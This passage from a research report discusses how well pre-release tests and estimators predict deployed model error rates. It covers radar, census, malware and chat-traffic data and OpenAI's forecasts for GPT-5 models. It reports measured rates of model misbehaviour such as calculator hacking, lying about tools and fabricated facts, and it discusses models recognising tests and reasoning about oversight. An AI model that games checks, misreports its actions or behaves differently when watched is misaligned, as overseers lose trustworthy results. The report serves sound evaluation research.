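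Confidence predicted error rates much less accurately for the radar detectors of Zang and colleagues. A radar on the coast of China recorded the sea for about a minute every hour over three days in November 2022, producing 71 recordings in conditions from calm to rough. The recordings include passing cargo ships, steel buoys and one simulated type of target. Zang and colleagues trained eight detectors, each on a single recording, and estimated each detector's error rate on the other 70. In the table, they average the absolute estimation errors so that each range of true error rates counts equally, which keeps hours with low error rates from dominating the result.

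| Estimation method | Average error, two classes (percentage points) | Average error, five classes (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | 32.2 | 38.3 |
| Test errors reweighted by confidence | 32.0 | 36.0 |
| Test error plus change in average confidence | 31.5 | 35.1 |
| ATC, using the highest confidence | 27.1 | 31.8 |
| Optimal transport | 3.8 | 9.5 |
| Optimal transport with a threshold | 2.2 | 6.2 |

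The first four methods underestimated high error rates, so they were least reliable when operators most needed a warning. In changed sea conditions, a detector could be highly confident and still wrong. Zang and colleagues developed the last two methods, which also use the known class proportions.

For example, suppose half of all radar readings contain a target. In rough seas, a detector reports a target in 90% of readings and is 95% confident in every answer. Average confidence gives an error rate of 5%. But if half the readings still contain a target, at least 40% of the answers must be wrong. *Optimal transport* calculates the smallest average change that would make the detector's probabilities match the known class shares. Here it gives 41%, because 40% of the readings must switch from "target" to "no target", a change of 0.95 each, and the other 60% change by 0.05 each. The version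 with a threshold counts the readings whose change exceeds the threshold, so a few extreme values have less influence.

This calculation assumes that the class shares have not changed. If 90% of readings contained a target, the detector could be nearly perfect, but the estimate would still be 41%. The estimate also misses mistakes that cancel out. If the detector confused 20% of targets with empty sea and 20% of empty readings with targets, it would still report a target half the time. If it were 95% confident in every reading, the estimated error rate would be 5%, but the true rate would be 20%. Zang and colleagues acknowledge that their method may not detect errors that preserve the overall class shares.

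The averages of 2.2 and 6.2 points also do not bound the error in any single hour. Labelling a random sample of readings from that hour would give such a bound.

### Comparing artificial and natural shifts

Amoukou and colleagues tested the same method on both kinds of shift. For natural shifts, they used US census data from 2014 to 2018 and predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000. They trained a separate model for each state and Puerto Rico on 2014 data, then tested each model on the other 50 places in all five years. The results below are from their main method.

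| Type of shift | Harmful shifts detected | False alarms among all alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Groups removed from training, then brought back | 83% | 11% |
| Other states and years in the census | 48% | 1.9% |

The method missed more than half of the harmful census shifts, although its alarms were more reliable there. When it detected a shift, it needed only about 430 cases on average. The simpler method of averaging predicted errors detected 67% of the artificial shifts but only 1% of the census ones.

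The two detection rates are not fully comparable. In the census experiment, any rise in the error rate counted as harmful. In the artificial-shift experiment, a shift counted only if the test with true errors would have raised an alarm. Some of the missed census shifts may therefore have been too small to matter or to detect. The artificial shifts also brought back groups that the error predictor could already have learned about, while the census shifts involved a different state, where the relation between a person's circumstances and income may differ.

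The census experiment also provides little evidence about a model that stays in one place. Every new data set came from another state, so even the results for later years reflect differences in both time and geography. The experimenters also chose when the data changed, switching to the new data after 3,300 cases.

Natural shifts were not always harder for estimators. The suitability filter made few serious mistakes on satellite images from later years, while ATC failed on radar recordings made within three days and on safety-classifier traffic with no introduced drift. The time since the test was therefore a poor guide to whether an estimate could be trusted. Before relying on an estimator, developers can hide the labels of several past periods from it and check its estimates against them, as in these experiments. That check covers only the kinds of change that occurred in those periods.

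## Observations of deployed models and their traffic

Since 2025, companies that run chat assistants have published large studies of how people use them, and OpenAI has compared forecasts of its models' behaviour with the rates it later measured. A topic's share of requests can change by 20 percentage points in a year, but topic shares are little help in estimating how often a model fails. Comparisons of forecast and measured rates are more informative, but there are few of them.

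### How fast chat traffic changes

For *How People Use ChatGPT* (2025), Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues sampled about 1.1 million conversations from consumer accounts between May 2024 and mid-2025. A language model sorted one message from each conversation by topic. The main topics had these approximate shares:

| Topic | July 2024 | July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Writing | 36% | 24% |
| Practical guidance | 29% | 29% |
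| Seeking information | 14% | 24% |
| Technical help, including programming | 12% | 5% |
| Multimedia, including making images | 2% | 7% |

Writing and technical help together fell from 48% of messages to 29%, so the total variation distance between the two months is at least 19 percentage points. It could be much larger, because requests within a topic can change while the topic's share stays the same.

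A total variation bound for a model tested in July 2024 would have had to allow for an error rate at least 19 percentage points higher a year later. The change in topics alone would probably have had a much smaller effect. For example, if a fixed model erred on 5% of information requests and 1% of everything else, its error rate would have risen from about 1.6% to 2.0%.

Multimedia requests spiked in April 2025, after ChatGPT gained new image-generation features, then settled above their earlier level. A developer who estimated a drift limit from earlier months would probably have set it too low for April.

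The share of messages unrelated to work rose from 53% in June 2024 to 73% in June 2025, while daily volume grew from 451 million messages to 2.6 billion. People who had signed up by mid-2024 changed their habits in nearly the same way as everyone else, which suggests that new users were not the main cause. A test on requests from long-standing users would therefore not have avoided the shift.

Anthropic publishes similar data about its Claude models in its Economic Index series. In the March edition, Anthropic (2026) found that the ten most common tasks made up 19% of use on Claude.ai. Three months earlier the figure had been 24%, according to The Decoder. Each figure comes from a one-week sample, so the two cannot show changes within a month or a season.

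For the June edition, Anthropic (2026) sampled conversations continuously. Personal use rose from about 35% of conversations on weekdays to just under 50% at weekends. That share therefore changed nearly as much between Friday and Saturday as ChatGPT's share of non-work messages did in a year. On April 14, the day before the US deadline for tax returns, tax questions were eight times as common as on an average day in May. A test on requests from one week in May would have given very little weight to tax questions. Developers can prepare for regular changes like these by testing on requests from every day of the week and every season.

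### Models tested on later data

Topic shares don't measure how often a model is wrong. Researchers measure that by training a model on data from one period and testing it on labelled data from later periods. The accuracy of the satellite-image model described earlier was fairly steady for three years and then fell, so past stability doesn't guarantee that a model will stay accurate in later years.

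Malware writers change their programs to avoid detection. Kalný, Jureček and Stamp (2026), in *Detecting Concept Drift in Evolving Malware Families Using Rule-Based Classifier Representations*, trained small decision trees to distinguish individual families of malware from harmless programs. They trained each tree on two months of files and tested it on files from the next two months. Accuracy stayed around 98% for four families but fell to 60% in the middle of the year for a fifth, wacatac. The average across these five families would then be about 90%, too high to reveal the failure on wacatac.

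The 98% shows that a delay of up to a few months did little harm for four families. It does not show that a single tree would stay accurate for a year, because Kalný and colleagues trained new trees for every period. They also left out about 10% of the files because the dates were unreliable, which they say may have made the task slightly easier.

They then checked whether changes in a tree's rules could predict changes in accuracy in the next period. One measure of rule changes correlated at 0.8 with the later change in accuracy for wacatac, but at −0.85 for another family, cosmu, so an operator could not have used the same warning sign for both. Predictions were more consistent for trees that distinguished two malware families, with an average correlation of 0.42 for the best measure. All these correlations come from a small number of two-month periods.

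Drift does not always occur, even in malware. Kalný and colleagues cite a 2012 study by Singh and colleagues that found no significant drift within the malware families it examined. However, the study covered few families and used only features visible without running the programs.

### Forecasts for GPT-5 models

Williams and colleagues made the comparison most directly relevant to pre-deployment tests. They had new models answer old conversations and checked their forecasts against conversations from OpenAI's GPT-5 series between August 2025 and March 2026. Across 60 forecasts for three releases, predicted and measured rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5.

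Williams and colleagues made the forecasts for the first two releases retrospectively. For GPT-5.4, they registered forecasts before release, then improved the simulation and registered new ones on April 20, 2026. The model was already in use by then, but they had not yet looked at the measured rates, which came from about 700,000 conversations between March 12 and 26. The table shows six of the 20 categories, in cases per 100,000 replies.

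| Behaviour | Previous model, measured | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |
| Extremist content | 0.9 | 1.3 | 4.6 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |

The forecasts were too low in 12 of the 20 categories, so they were not upper bounds. Multiplying every forecast by four would have produced upper bounds for 19 categories, but including calculator hacking would have required a factor of 21. Nobody could have known these factors before seeing the results, and the next release may need different ones.

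Sampling error does not explain why the forecast for calculator hacking was too low. OpenAI says the method cannot measure behaviours that occur less than once in 200,000 messages, which suggests that it simulated about 200,000 replies. The forecast would then rest on about three cases. An exact binomial calculation gives an upper limit of 3.9 per 100,000 at 95% confidence. The measured rate was nine times higher, so a standard test bound would have failed.

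Williams and colleagues also compared their simulation with the assumption that each behaviour would stay as common as it was in the previous model. The simulation did better in 11 of 20 categories, but its average score was not better on the measure they had chosen in advance (p = 0.66). It did better in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but this is of limited use because developers don't know before release which rates will change.

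The simulation was better at predicting whether a behaviour would become more or less common. For types of disallowed content whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, it predicted the direction correctly in 12 of 13 cases across the three releases, while a test made of prompts that had caused trouble before was right in 7. The simulation was wrong only about sexual content in GPT-5.2, where it predicted a fall but the rate rose from 53.0 to 88.7 per 100,000.

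Williams and colleagues ran GPT-5.4 on two sets of conversations, one from users of GPT-5.2 and one from its own users, to separate the effect of changed traffic from flaws in the simulation. The difference between the two simulations shows the effect of changed traffic, and the difference between the second simulation and the measured rates shows that of flaws in the simulation. The two effects can partly cancel, so a forecast can be accurate even when both are large.

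The 2.5-fold figure given earlier is the largest effect of changed traffic. The two sets of conversations were between six weeks and three and a half months apart, so the figure is evidence about drift over a few months. Williams and colleagues warn that it does not show how accurate their forecasts would be after a sudden change in what models can do.

### Forecasts from old public conversations

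Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, tried the same method with much older conversations. They took about 100,000 from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024 whose users had agreed to share their chats, and had five recent OpenAI models write new final replies. They used the rates of 19 kinds of misbehaviour in these replies to forecast the rates in real use. About 95% of the forecasts were within a factor of 11 of the measured rate.

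In a similar comparison for three of these models, Williams and colleagues found that the average error was a factor of 2.44 with WildChat and 1.75 with recent private conversations. WildChat's older conversations were therefore still informative. The difference may not be due to age alone, because WildChat's users had chosen to share their chats and may have avoided sensitive subjects.

The average also covers large differences between kinds of behaviour. Sheahan and Carroll chose six categories that seemed most connected with agentic use, in which a model carries out long tasks with tools. Errors in these categories were about 37 times larger than in the others. WildChat consists mostly of short chats, with no more than two user messages in about two thirds of the sampled conversations. Old inputs worked reasonably well for uses that already existed in 2023, but could not represent uses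 that had barely begun.

### Rare failures at larger scale

Even if traffic doesn't change, a test can miss failures that are almost certain to occur in a large deployment. If a failure occurs on average once in ten million conversations, a simulation of one million has about a 10% chance of including it. A deployment with a billion conversations would have about 100 cases.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, developed a way to forecast such failures before any have occurred. Language models choose their words partly at random, so a model that nearly always refuses a dangerous request may occasionally answer it. Jones and colleagues estimate the probability of a harmful answer for each test request, then extrapolate from the riskiest ones:

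1. Calculate the probability p of a harmful answer to each test request.
2. Take the ten requests with the highest values of p.
3. Fit a straight line relating −ln(−ln p) to the logarithm of n, where one request in n has a probability of at least p.
4. Extend the line to the larger values of n expected after release.

Suppose one test request in 100 has a probability of at least 10⁻⁶, and one in 1,000 has a probability of at least 10⁻⁴. The exponent shrinks by a third, from 6 to 4, when n grows tenfold. If this pattern continues, one request in 10,000 has a probability of at least 0.2%, and one in 100,000 has a probability of at least 1.7%. The justification for extrapolating comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that studies maxima. The upper tails of many distributions approach a few standard shapes, and the straight line corresponds to one of them.

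Jones and colleagues tested the method on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base versions of both. They had another model write 100,000 requests for instructions on making each of 19 dangerous chemical or biological substances. They used between 100 and 1,000 of these requests to forecast the highest probability of a harmful output among 10,000 to 90,000 others. In most of these experiments, they measured the probability of a particular harmful sentence or keyword, which is easier to calculate than the probability of a useful answer.

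The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, so some forecasts missed by far more than a factor of ten. A simpler method that fitted a normal distribution to all the test requests had an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude, and its forecasts were too low 72% of the time.

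The experiment drew its "deployment" requests from the same generator as its test requests, so it shows how risk grows with the number of requests when their distribution stays the same. Jones and colleagues point out that data from a small trial release can make the test requests more realistic but cannot account for changes over time. If users later invent a better way around a model's refusals, the riskiest requests may no longer follow the fitted line.

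### Models that recognise a test

A model may also behave differently when it detects that it is being tested, which can make the results misleading even if users' requests never change. According to OpenAI's alignment blog, this detection has already affected the results of some tests of model behaviour.

A fixed model can react only to its inputs, so it can recognise a test only from cues that distinguish test inputs from traffic, such as exam-style questions. These differences exist from the first day of release, so a limit on drift does not cover them, and neither does repeating the same test every month.

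Williams and colleagues measured GPT-5.2's recognition of tests in three ways. They asked a separate copy of the model to classify conversations as tests or real use. They also used monitors to search the model's written reasoning for statements that it was in an alignment test, and for any thoughts about how people oversee it.

| Measure | Real use | Simulated deployment | Conventional tests |
|---|---|---|---|
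| Classified as a test | 5.4% | 5.1% | 98.9–100% |
| Reasoning mentions an alignment test | 0.018% | 0.007% | 0–26.8% |
| Reasoning about oversight | 0.12% | 0.08% | 0.8–76% |

The first measure shows whether a model can recognise a test when asked, and the other two show whether it thinks about tests or oversight without being asked. These can give different results. When asked, the model classified every run of one standard programming test as a test, but its own reasoning in those runs never mentioned an alignment test. The highest figure in the second row comes from tests of whether a model schemes against its developers. A monitor found that awareness of being tested affected the model's decisions much more often in those tests than in real use.

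Test recognition probably does not explain the 21-fold miss on calculator hacking. For GPT-5.4, the simulation forecast 2.7 replies per 100,000 in which the model's reasoning mentioned an evaluation, and the measured rate was 2.2. Williams and colleagues suspect the main cause was a sampling pipeline different from the one used for real traffic. But a model could recognise a test without mentioning it in its reasoning, and the monitors would not detect it.

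A good test result can also be hard to interpret if the model recognizes the test. Ivanov quotes the system card for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, which describes the model's safety tests. The outside evaluator Apollo Research found no egregious misalignment in its preliminary testing, but the model often said that it was being tested. Ivanov reports that Apollo gave this as a reason it could not properly evaluate the model's alignment.

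### How users react to a model

Simulated deployment cannot include users' reactions to the new model. OpenAI says that users' adaptation to a model's new abilities is a major concern for the method. For example, image requests jumped in April 2025, and no sample of earlier ChatGPT conversations could have contained the right share of them because the feature did not yet exist.

Williams and colleagues simulated only one reply per conversation. In preliminary trials, simulating several replies did not noticeably improve their forecasts. Their main comparison for GPT-5.4 covers roughly the second and third weeks after release, so it does not capture habits people formed later.

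Users may also get better at using a model. PPC Land reports that in Anthropic's data from February 2026, people who had used Claude for at least six months had successful conversations more often than newer users. The difference remained after Anthropic controlled for the task, the choice of model, the country and the use case. If practice is the cause, a fixed model's failure rate could fall over time even if the mix of topics stayed the same. But Anthropic compared different people, and those who kept using Claude may have been more skilled from the start.

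### Updates, labels and missing failures

Records of chat assistants seldom follow a single fixed model for long, because developers update system prompts and a product name can cover more than one model. In a system card update for GPT-5.6, OpenAI distinguishes versions released in August from July versions that remained in use in some products.

The measured rates also depend on an automatic grader, because Williams and colleagues used GPT-5 to label both the simulated and the real replies. If GPT-5 missed half of all cases in both, the forecasts could look accurate even though the true rates were twice as high as the measured ones. The comparison tests whether the forecasts predict the grader's labels, so the grader's accuracy needs a separate check.

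The forecasts left out business accounts, temporary chats, conversations with attached files and users who had not agreed to let OpenAI train on their data. *How People Use ChatGPT* has similar gaps and also excludes deleted conversations and banned accounts. If people who misuse a model are more likely to delete their conversations or lose their accounts, the topic shares understate misuse.

Counts of failures omit any kind that nobody has noticed. Williams and colleagues searched the GPT-5.4 conversations for new kinds of misalignment and found none. They assumed the search would find any kind that appeared at least ten times in about 700,000 conversations. The search would have found calculator hacking, the only new kind they knew of in earlier releases, but they describe this as limited evidence of the search's sensitivity because calculator hacking was relatively common.

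User complaints are another, incomplete source of evidence. OpenAI searched for conversations in which the user's mood worsened and found that they were about twice as likely to contain a problem. This method would miss many factual errors, because a user who believes a false answer has no reason to get annoyed. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) likewise warns that a lack of observed failures does not establish that a model is reliable across settings.
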